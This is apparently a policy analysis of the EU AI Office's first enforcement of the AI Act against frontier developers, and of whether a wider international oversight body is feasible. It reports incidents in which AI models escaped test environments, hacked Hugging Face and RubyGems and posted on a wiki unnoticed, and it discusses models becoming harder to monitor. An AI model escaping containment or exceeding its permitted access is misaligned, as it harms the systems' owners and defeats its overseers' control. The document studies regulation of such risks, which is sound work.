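Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August, and the 29th was a Saturday.

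The Commission sent one set of requests, on safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes questions about protecting models from theft by people or by other AI systems. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor a model after release.

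The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Press reports often give "more than 30" as the total number of recipients, but Mondaq and Nemko Digital apply that figure only to this set, so the total may be higher.

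The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In early September Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, by November she described a request to all the main AI companies. Either she was speaking loosely or the Commission had questioned more companies in between. OpenAI and Anthropic were certainly among the recipients, and Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* reports that several Chinese companies were too.

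Mätzler reports that the requests were headed "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion. A company may ignore a request of that name in a competition case and, as Mondaq explains, now also in a case about an AI system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. But Article 91 obliges a GPAI provider to answer, whatever the heading. The heading was still a poor choice, because a company facing a fine for not answering could argue that the Commission had led it to believe an answer was optional. This issue has had no practical effect so far because, according to Virkkunen, all the companies have replied.

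Virkkunen also said that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. That requirement is in the Code, not the Act, so Meta, for example, could answer truthfully that it used none and deny any breach.

### Whether the August requests concerned the incidents

Several reports in October linked the requests to the attacks, including cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico added that the AI Office had acted on the advice of the Scientific Panel.

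These reports probably describe the August requests rather than a separate round, because the subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were the same as in August. If the panel's advice came from its special meeting on loss of control, it cannot have prompted the August requests, because the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page dates that meeting to 9 October.

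According to Constantin, the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The August requests therefore dealt with the weakness behind the incidents, but they seem to have been about companies' general practice rather than the incidents themselves. In November, Virkkunen described only the later questions as being about specific incidents, which fits this reading.

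Constantin also relays a Euronews claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. If true, this is an early sign that the legal power adds something to voluntary cooperation, but the replies have not been published and Constantin's outlet did not verify the claim.

### The questions of 6 November

Virkkunen revealed the second round of requests to four Portuguese journalists on 9 November. DN reported that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, a spokesperson later said the Commission had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This may prove the most important question, because a developer that cannot follow what its model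 is doing will not notice the next escape.

The Commission was slow to ask how many incidents there had been. Its officials knew about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches by 31 July, when they said they would see whether a more formal follow-up was necessary. They asked the specific questions 14 weeks later. Part of the delay is understandable, since the powers did not begin until 2 August and new cases kept emerging in September.

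It is less clear why only two companies received the November questions. Virkkunen said other companies had also had incidents, and Google had disclosed one that closely resembled Anthropic's. The Commission may have had fuller reports from Google, but it has not said so.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which it must do before it can fine a provider, and on 9 November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possibility. Euronews and Punto Informatico both wrote of an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word.

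### What the companies reported to the AI Office

The two companies' record of reporting incidents is mixed:

| Incident | What the Commission received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models and RubyGems, May | No report, as the Commission has acknowledged |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki, spring | A report by 7 September, on a date the Commission would not give |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July | A briefing before OpenAI went public |
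| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed in July | A briefing before Anthropic went public |

The account of the two briefings comes from Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It contradicts Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The officials were in a better position to know, though they also had an interest in appearing well informed. But a private briefing is not a formal incident report, and the officials said the companies still had more to tell them.

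In November, Virkkunen told ECO and the other journalists that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

The wiki supports her explanation. Outside researchers found the agents' posts, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office's had caught. Companies have to report only the incidents they know of, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has fewer to report. But ignorance does not explain all of the delay, because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

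The companies also have a reasonable complaint about the rules. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has "a clear standard for how to report misalignment". The Code's deadlines depend on the harm done, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that thousands of posts by agents on an abandoned site are not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

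Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said of the wiki report that such documents are "not just a tick-box" and must describe precisely what the company will do. He did not say whether companies must report escapes that do no damage. The Commission could settle this quickly by issuing guidance. European aviation law requires airlines to report near-misses as well as accidents, because near-misses are more frequent and reveal the same weaknesses. This reasoning applies at least as well to models that escape from tests.

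### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Most of the Act's duties depend on a provider "placing" a model on the market. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* summarises the AI Office's view that this happens when the model first becomes available in the EU. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a GPAI model contains a similar exception.

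Critics of the Commission rely on this wording. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules leave Europeans "unprotected" during the testing phase. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released. The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for the Commission because OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

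The Commission rejects the criticism, but its representatives have not all given the same reason. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model that goes on sale on 1 June 2027, escapes from a test in late April and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Lyon. The answer depends on whose reading is right:

| Who holds the view | When the duties begin | What Heron's developer would owe |
|---|---|---|
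| The Commission, in its statement to Soares | At the start of the main training run, in January | A secure test environment from the beginning, as well as a report and a remedy after the escape |
| A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico | When the model escapes and affects the EU market, in April | A report and a remedy, but no penalty for the weak test environment |
| The critics | On release, in June | Nothing under the Act in April, and nothing later if the developer cancels the release |

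Regnier's position lies between the first two rows. He said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Providers must also notify the Commission of a large model while it is still in training. It would be odd for the legislators to mention development if the Act did not cover it.

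The critics can reply that both rules assume a model that eventually goes on sale. On this view, a provider must have dealt with the risks of development by the day of release and is responsible for them from then on, so the deadline never arrives for a research model that stays in the laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin similarly says that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

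The Act offers less support for the idea that an escape makes the rules apply. It covers AI systems abroad if people use their output in the EU, but that rule does not mention models. EU competition law applies to conduct abroad that has substantial and foreseeable effects in Europe, and the Commission might ask the Court of Justice to reason the same way here. But competition law forbids certain conduct wherever it happens, whereas the duties in the AI Act start with a sale or a release.

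A court would have to decide whether a model is still being tested once it has left the test environment, and whether its escape counts as testing in real-world conditions. The latter seems unlikely, since the Act uses that term for planned trials of AI systems. If the developer later trained the research model further and sold it, the court would also have to decide whether the version sold was the same model. The Commission's non-binding guidelines suggest that it would be.

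The Commission would also have to prove that the incident affected the EU. Officials treat the Hugging Face attack as an example of such an effect, though the company is usually described as American. In November the Commission was still asking which incidents had taken place in Europe, so it may not have had that evidence. The best-documented incidents also happened before 2 August, and the Commission probably cannot fine a provider for a breach that had ended by then. A failure to report, however, arguably continues until the provider submits the report.

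The Commission should therefore begin with a model that was on sale in the EU when it escaped, because the exclusion covers only testing before release and would not protect the provider. DN names Opus 4.7, a commercial Anthropic model, among those that exceeded their limits. If any of the breaches happened after that model's release, the Commission could examine Anthropic's containment without first winning the argument about research. However, Anthropic has been fairly open about its incidents, and making an example of it could discourage other companies from disclosing theirs.

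Pandit suggests looking at the commitments in the Code, under which OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He also proposes cutting models off from the internet until their developer has solved the problem. Relying on the commitments is practical, and a signatory would find it embarrassing to argue that its own promises do not count. But the Code is only a way to comply with the Act, so if the Act does not cover a research model, the Commission cannot use the Code to punish the developer for what the model did.

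Victims still have some legal protection, since national laws against hacking and the EU's data protection rules can apply. Compensation is less certain. Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, and the EU has shelved a separate proposal on liability for AI.

A new law could easily avoid this dispute. It could require developers to contain every model above the compute threshold, and to report any escape, from the start of training, whether or not they intend to sell the model. Smaller models would be exempt, so the rule would not restrict ordinary research. EU legislators adopted the AI Omnibus two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so they could not consider this example.

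### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office needs other ways to learn of incidents that companies miss or don't disclose. Mätzler lists three channels: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool had been open since November 2025, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) presents it as part of the July launch.

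Companies that build on a GPAI model have the strongest position, because Article 89 gives them a right to complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. Their complaint has to explain the facts and name the rules they think were broken. According to Mondaq, a complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for a formal request, though it does not decide anything by itself. These companies see how a model behaves in daily use, but they depend on the provider and may not want to accuse it.

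Article 89 gives no such right to outside researchers, like those who discovered the wiki, or to the victim of an attack, unless the victim builds on the model. They can use the complaint tool, but the Act does not oblige the AI Office to answer them. A duty to reply within a fixed time would help, and the AI Omnibus already created such a duty for requests from national authorities.

Employees are the most valuable source for incidents inside a laboratory. They can report confidentially through the whistleblower tool, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. However, an engineer in San Francisco will usually depend on American law for protection against dismissal.

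The Commission has not published figures for any of the channels. A yearly count of complaints, including how many led to an information request, would show whether anyone uses the channels and whether the Office acts on what it receives.

### The pace compared with the DSA

The DSA is the best benchmark for speed because the same Commission department enforces it, often against the same companies. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began in late August 2023.

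| Step | DSA | GPAI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Powers begin | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal requests | 12 October 2023, to X, after 48 days | 24 August 2026, after 22 days |
| First formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, against X, after 115 days | None announced by 2 December 2026, after 122 days |
| First fine | 5 December 2025, €120 million for X, after about 27 months | None |

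The AI Office sent its first information requests in less than half the time the DSA team took. The DSA team opened its first case at a point in its timeline equivalent to 25 November, and the AI Office had not opened one by early December, though a delay of about a week means little. If the AI Office took as long as the DSA team to issue a fine, its first would come in November 2028.

The comparison makes the AI Office look better than it should in one way, because providers' duties had already applied for a year when its powers began, and it had spent that year in talks with providers. On the other hand, the AI Office is dealing with incidents that had hardly any precedent, while illegal content on X was a familiar kind of problem and no one disputed that the DSA applied to the platform.

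The DSA record also shows that one can infer little from a large round of information requests. Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) covered a round sent to 17 companies in January 2024, and Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising* covered another sent to eight services in March. Many of the recipients never faced a fine. The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, one of the 17 companies, in March 2024 and fined it €550 million more than two years later, in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

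That pace is tolerable for an online shop, whose faults in 2024 may still be there in 2026, but a frontier model may be out of use within a year. Pandit warns that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. To affect the models that caused trouble in 2026, the Commission would need its faster tools, such as binding commitments or an order to change safeguards.

### American action on the same incidents

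The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but Virkkunen noted in November that several American states were investigating the incidents. California has sued OpenAI.

Fortune (2026) found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, although the EU's AI Act might require it to. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

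A lawsuit is more visible than an information request. California has to set out its accusations in a public complaint, and it can then demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Almost everything known about the Commission's questions comes from press briefings. But California must convince a judge before it obtains a penalty or an injunction, while the Commission can impose a fine that stands unless the provider gets a court to overturn it. The lawsuit is therefore closer to the Commission's opening of formal proceedings than to its final decision.

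California's action weakens the argument that only a specialised regulator can respond to such incidents. It also shows an advantage of having several enforcers, since one state can sue while others are still gathering facts. In Europe, no national authority could have done the same under the GPAI chapter. Unlike the Commission, however, California cannot order a model off the market in 27 countries or require its developer to let officials test it because of concerns about its risks. If the Commission never uses those powers, an ordinary lawsuit may be more effective.

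### Signs of progress and signs of stalling

Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that its first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The six-month mark is 2 February 2027.

The results of the copyright requests are the easiest to check. In August, more than 30 companies had not published a summary of their training data, and anyone can look on their websites to see how many have done so since. If most of them publish summaries with useful detail, the requests will have worked without any fines. If a company still has no summary by the spring and faces no proceedings, other providers will conclude that they can ignore the duty to publish one.

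A good result for the incidents would be a public account of how many there were, which ones the companies should have reported and what the developers have changed. The Commission could publish this without revealing trade secrets or details useful to attackers. It should also take a position on the missing RubyGems report. An infringement decision would be clearest, but even a reasoned statement that OpenAI should have reported the incident would show other developers which incidents they have to report.

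Formal steps would be stronger evidence than more requests. The open letter that Uuk summarises calls for evaluations and, as more severe measures, fines and removal from the market. An evaluation of one of the models involved would be the most useful of these, because it would test the Commission's claim to authority over models that escape during testing. If the provider refused and went to court, the case would delay the evaluation but would settle whether the Commission has that authority.

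The procedure will have stalled if the Commission is still "analysing" the August replies a year after it received them, or sends a third round of questions on the same incidents. It would also be a warning sign if the Commission again learned about new escapes from newspapers. Regnier has argued that the rules are working because they have already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the information has made any model safer.

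## What would carry over to a body with wider membership

The case for treating the AI Office as a precedent rests on four premises:

1. The member states gave up real power over GPAI providers.
2. The body that received the power uses it.
3. Developers based elsewhere comply.
4. The conditions that made this possible in the EU could exist in a body with wider membership.

The first premise holds more in law than in practice. No government can veto a Commission decision against a provider, but most of the 27 member states had little practical power to lose. Slovenia alone could not have achieved much by ordering OpenAI to hand over its test results, but it gained a share in an effective power to do so by acting with 26 other states.

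The evidence for the second and third premises covers only the mildest power, the request for information. Virkkunen said all the companies had answered the August requests. Answering questions demands little of a developer, and no foreign provider is known to have refused a Commission demand and later complied.

The fourth premise matters most to other countries, because even a perfect record at the EU AI Office would be little evidence of how a body that could not enforce its decisions would perform.

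### Five conditions and who could meet them

A wider body could be a coalition of the EU and countries such as Canada, the UK and Australia, or a global body that includes the United States and China. Most of the EU's conditions would be easier to reproduce in the coalition.

| Condition | What the EU has | Closest equivalent with wider membership |
|---|---|---|
| A common court | The Court of Justice | The Seabed Disputes Chamber, for deep-sea mining |
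| Law that binds firms directly | EU regulations | The International Seabed Authority's contracts with mining companies |
| Majority voting | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population | Weighted voting at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| A shared budget | The EU budget | Members' contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| A market that firms will not leave | About 450 million people | None, unless members agree to act together |

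States can set up a common court and give an international body direct power over firms without forming a union like the EU, as they have done for deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, signs contracts with companies that want to explore or mine the ocean floor. It can fine those companies or suspend their rights, and members must enforce the rulings of the convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber as they would those of their own highest courts.

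But the United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied through its American subsidiary for a US licence instead. A court can do little about a company backed by a powerful non-member. If the United States also stayed out of an AI oversight body, the leading American developers would have similar backing without having to move.

A coalition could bind firms if each member's parliament passed a law making the body's decisions enforceable in national courts. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already adopt most single-market laws and share their own enforcement authority and court. Canada might do something similar. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports that the two sides plan to define an "ever-closer association", short of membership, by their 2027 summit. If that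 association covered AI, Canada could adopt the AI Act's GPAI chapter. But it would then be applying rules it had no vote on, an arrangement that has long been contentious in Norway.

Majority voting would be harder to reproduce. EU governments accept defeat on one law partly because they expect to win on others, and a body that dealt only with AI would have nothing else to offer the losers. At the IMF, the largest decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States can block them alone because it holds about 16.5%. The United States and China would probably demand at least the same power in a global AI body. A veto over the rules would still be tolerable if officials decided individual cases under them, as Commission officials do in the EU.

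Funding is the smallest obstacle to a body with wider membership. The AI Office started with €46.5 million, while the IAEA's members contribute more than €400 million a year to its regular budget. A large contributor could withhold its share, but a fee on providers would reduce that risk.

The EU's experience with market size is encouraging but mixed. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. Meta stayed too, but the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in September 2024, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. A developer can thus withhold one model without giving up the market. Adding the UK, Canada and Australia would create an economy more than a third larger than the EU's and make withholding a model more expensive. But a withdrawal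 order from the Commission applies in all 27 member states, whereas a coalition's sales ban would fail if one member declined to enforce it.

Another advantage of the EU, usually overlooked, is that its members are mostly military allies, and none of them fears that another will use a more capable model against it. A global body would send inspectors into American and Chinese laboratories that each government regards as part of its national security, and the EU has never had to design inspections for rivals.

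### Power over one's own companies

Five of the six developers at or near the frontier that signed the Code are American. A critic can therefore say that EU governments gave up little by agreeing to supervise mostly other countries' firms, and that their agreement is weak evidence of what Washington would accept for OpenAI. A region that mainly uses AI has more to gain from supervision, and less to lose, than one that develops it. Von der Leyen came close to describing the EU as such a region in September 2026, when she said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*).

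Mistral's case is partial evidence that a state will accept supranational oversight of its leading developer. France resisted the rules in 2023 but later accepted them, and it can't veto a fine on Mistral. However, Mistral's technology trails that of its American and Chinese competitors, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) notes, so France put less at risk than the United States would by joining a wider body. The Commission is also not known to have acted against Mistral. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, contributed to the EU leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November. Leaders who take a company's advice on AI policy would be unhappy if the Commission took its model off the market.

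The objection will become easier to test if European industrial policy succeeds. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports plans for seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for developing models, with around €30 billion in expected investment. If these centres produce a European rival to OpenAI, the Commission will have to supervise a company that several governments helped to build.

EU members have, however, given up control over their own firms in two other sensitive industries.

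The Euratom Treaty, in force since 1958, lets European inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is used only as declared. They have access at all times to the relevant places, records and people. If an operator refuses them access, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice to order it. The Commission can also impose penalties on operators, ranging from a warning to the withdrawal of their nuclear material. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel manufacturer in Germany, under outside administration for four months because of an undeclared export, and the Court rejected the company's challenge in 1993. The treaty exempts material intended for defence, so France could develop nuclear weapons outside the safeguards.

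Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. These now number more than 110, hold over 80% of the area's banking assets, and include Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas. The ECB can fine them or withdraw their licences. In June 2017 it declared two banks in the Veneto region to be failing, which forced the Italian government to wind them up at an immediate cost of nearly €5 billion. National authorities kept daily supervision of smaller banks, as Germany had wanted for most of its savings banks.

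These cases show that states sometimes give up power over companies they care about. French and German banks matter far more to their governments than Mistral does. The prospect of practical benefits persuaded the governments. In the 1950s, Europe depended on the United States for enriched uranium, and credible safeguards made it easier to obtain. In June 2012, during the debt crisis, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could support banks directly once a single supervisor existed.

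An AI body would need something comparable to offer. Access to advanced models for cyber defence is the obvious candidate, especially since the American ban of June 2026, but only the developers and the US government can grant it. A coalition without the United States would have to offer computing power, shared testing or protection from attacks. These might attract Canada but would hardly persuade the United States to join.

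Both supervisors rely on the EU's own Court, so neither case resolves the doubt about wider membership. Membership can grow, though, as it did in banking when Bulgaria and Croatia voluntarily joined the ECB's supervision in 2020, before either used the euro.

### Whether the EU will confront American companies

In an AFP story carried by The New Indian Express, an unnamed EU official admitted that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because it depends on US technology. The admission deserves weight because officials rarely volunteer that they may not carry out their own threats. But it is one person's forecast, made before the Commission had faced such a decision under the AI Act.

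The American pressure is public. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition among large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, from entering the country.

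The Commission maintains that the Act works and can be enforced "against any provider". Its best evidence is its enforcement of other laws, under which it fined Google and X despite the threats and has now imposed billions of dollars in fines on American companies.

A fine on Google is not quite the same test, because Google had no intention of switching off its search engine in Europe, whereas Washington did cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, for two weeks according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Commission would be most exposed if it ordered the withdrawal of a model that European companies rely on, because it would be causing part of the damage itself. It can probably be much bolder with fines and demands for access. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing and operational independence, which would help it resist pressure inside Brussels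 but would not reduce Europe's dependence on American technology.

A wider body would face the same pressure with less protection. EU members negotiate trade together, so a tariff aimed at France for its vote on an AI case can bring a response from all 27, while Canada and Australia would each have to bear retaliation alone. The body's staff could also become targets. The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), issued with Canada on 30 October, regrets American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which has more than 120 member states.

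American policy could change. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global rules after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time. Congress cannot easily pass a law over the president's veto, and the Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, so a binding American commitment before 2029 remains unlikely.

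### Spreading the rules without a new body

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries through the market. Sometimes foreign legislators copy an EU law, and sometimes companies follow it everywhere because one global product is cheaper than two. The GDPR's privacy rules spread both ways.

Other legislators can easily copy the EU law's compute threshold and its tested vocabulary, including the distinction between a model and the systems built on it. They may change the details, as South Korea and California did by setting their highest compute thresholds at ten times the EU's figure. But copying the law does not give a country technical staff or a large market, as South Korea's low fines and grace period show. Twenty countries with similar laws would still run twenty separate investigations of the same model unless they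 agreed to recognise each other's findings.

*Following the Code everywhere.* A developer normally trains one model for the world, so it makes sense to assess the risks once and use the same safety framework for all customers. This benefits people in Brazil or India without any action by their governments. But signing the Code binds a company only for models on the EU market. The company can release a model elsewhere first, and it need not send Brazil the incident reports it must send the AI Office. Other authorities could close part of this gap. California's law already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer uses one framework for both laws, California can also enforce commitments the developer made to comply with EU rules.

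The AI Office could also share what it learns, as Christoph hopes. For example, it could use its legal power to obtain a version of a model without safeguards, test it and share the results with Canada. Von der Leyen has proposed such joint work with Canada, the UK and others, covering model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

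Confidentiality is the main legal obstacle to sharing EU evaluations with other countries. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if an agreement protects it. The British and Canadian institutes have no regulatory powers, so it is doubtful that they qualify. The EU and Canada have just negotiated a new cooperation agreement for their competition authorities, and a similar agreement for AI could name the institutes. The EU also has no known evaluation to share yet.

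### The global pact

On 21 September 2026 the presidents and prime ministers of about 20 countries, together with von der Leyen, issued a joint statement. Counts differ slightly between reports, partly because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the rapid development of the most advanced models poses serious risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists its main requests:

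- developers should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should look into founding an international institution that would write common standards, check whether developers meet them and call governments together once models reach certain levels of ability.

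The EU could contribute working versions of much of this: a compute threshold, a legal duty to assess dangerous models before release, deadlines in the Code for reporting incidents, and a procedure for testing models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

The list of signatories matters more than these gaps. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed the statement, but the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not, so it lacked the home governments of nearly every frontier developer. France's absence fits the pattern of 2023, when the governments with the most promising developers resisted binding rules. According to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), French finance minister Roland Lescure told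 reporters that calls to slow down came from American companies that wanted to stay in first place.

Some of the missing governments may still join an agreement. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker one during the UK's G20 presidency. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior American and Chinese officials met the day before the statement and promised further talks on AI safety. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic text of 10 November, is more cautious. It states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which leaves room for a global body as one institution among several.

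The United States is also building its own alliance on AI supply chains, Pax Silica. On 15 November, it signed the alliance's San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists a planned working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries saw risks to their freedom to regulate. The declaration is not binding, and in *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*, Key4biz nonetheless expected the Commission to sign within days.

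Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September statement and the American declaration. They evidently see no need to choose between them while neither is binding. A treaty that let a common body withdraw an American model from their markets would force them to choose.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a more modest body, a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. In a press notice of August 2026, the FSB (2026) describes its work as coordinating national authorities and promoting effective policies, with members from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It can't order a bank or a government to do anything. It can do little more than urge them to act, as its chair, Andrew Bailey, does in the same notice when he calls on governments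 to support the safe release of AI models.

Even so, the Financial Stability Board has influence. Since 2011 it has published a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators require the listed banks to hold more capital. A Technology Stability Board could similarly list the models that pose systemic risk, and its members could apply their own laws to those models. The Commission already has to publish such a list for the EU.

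Canada's plans for the board go further than the FSB's work, which does not include examining individual banks. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told reporters in September that the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That would require testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models. Without legal powers, the board would depend on developers' consent, as the UK institute does. The EU could partly make up for this by evaluating models under Article 92 and sharing the results, though only for models that the AI Act covers.

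Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would be set up. The open letter that Uuk summarises asked EU leaders to support the board. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, which would be a good time to say whether the EU would pay for the board and share information with it.

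### Template or special case

Von der Leyen is among those who see the EU's rules as a template. She said in her September speech that the rules put Europe in a position to shape global efforts, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Benifei wants the EU to work with middle powers such as Canada on rules "that no power or company can dictate".

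Their strongest support comes from the EU's own beginnings. In 1951 six states, some of which had been at war with each other six years earlier, put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It could directly fine the states' own firms, which made the raw materials of weapons, and the same treaty created a court to review its decisions. The founders started without a common court or binding European law, so a wider body need not wait for either. The political scientist Ernst Haas studied this community in the 1950s and argued that cooperation in one industry creates pressure to extend it to others. On that view, joint testing of models could lead to joint decisions about them.

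Those who consider the EU a special case can reply that the six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community had unusual reasons for creating it. France wanted a hold on German industry, West Germany wanted to regain its sovereignty, and the United States strongly supported the plan. Today's US government opposes an equivalent for AI. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik explained European integration by governments' economic interests, and argued that they delegated power to ensure that profitable bargains were kept. The AI Act fits his account, since a common rulebook protects trade within the single market. Australia and Canada share no comparable market with the EU. Those who see a special case can also point to Canada's proposal for global AI oversight, since Canada is one of the EU's closest partners and chose as its model the Financial Stability Board, which has no binding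 powers.

The special-case argument is convincing against a global supranational body in the near future, but weaker against a coalition, whose members could create a court and binding powers by treaty if they wanted them enough. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less demanding design. An international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI, and members would refuse AI products from countries that failed. National courts and authorities would enforce the rules, and the EU could probably qualify early. But if the United States stayed out, members would have to stop buying American AI, and few of them could do without it now.
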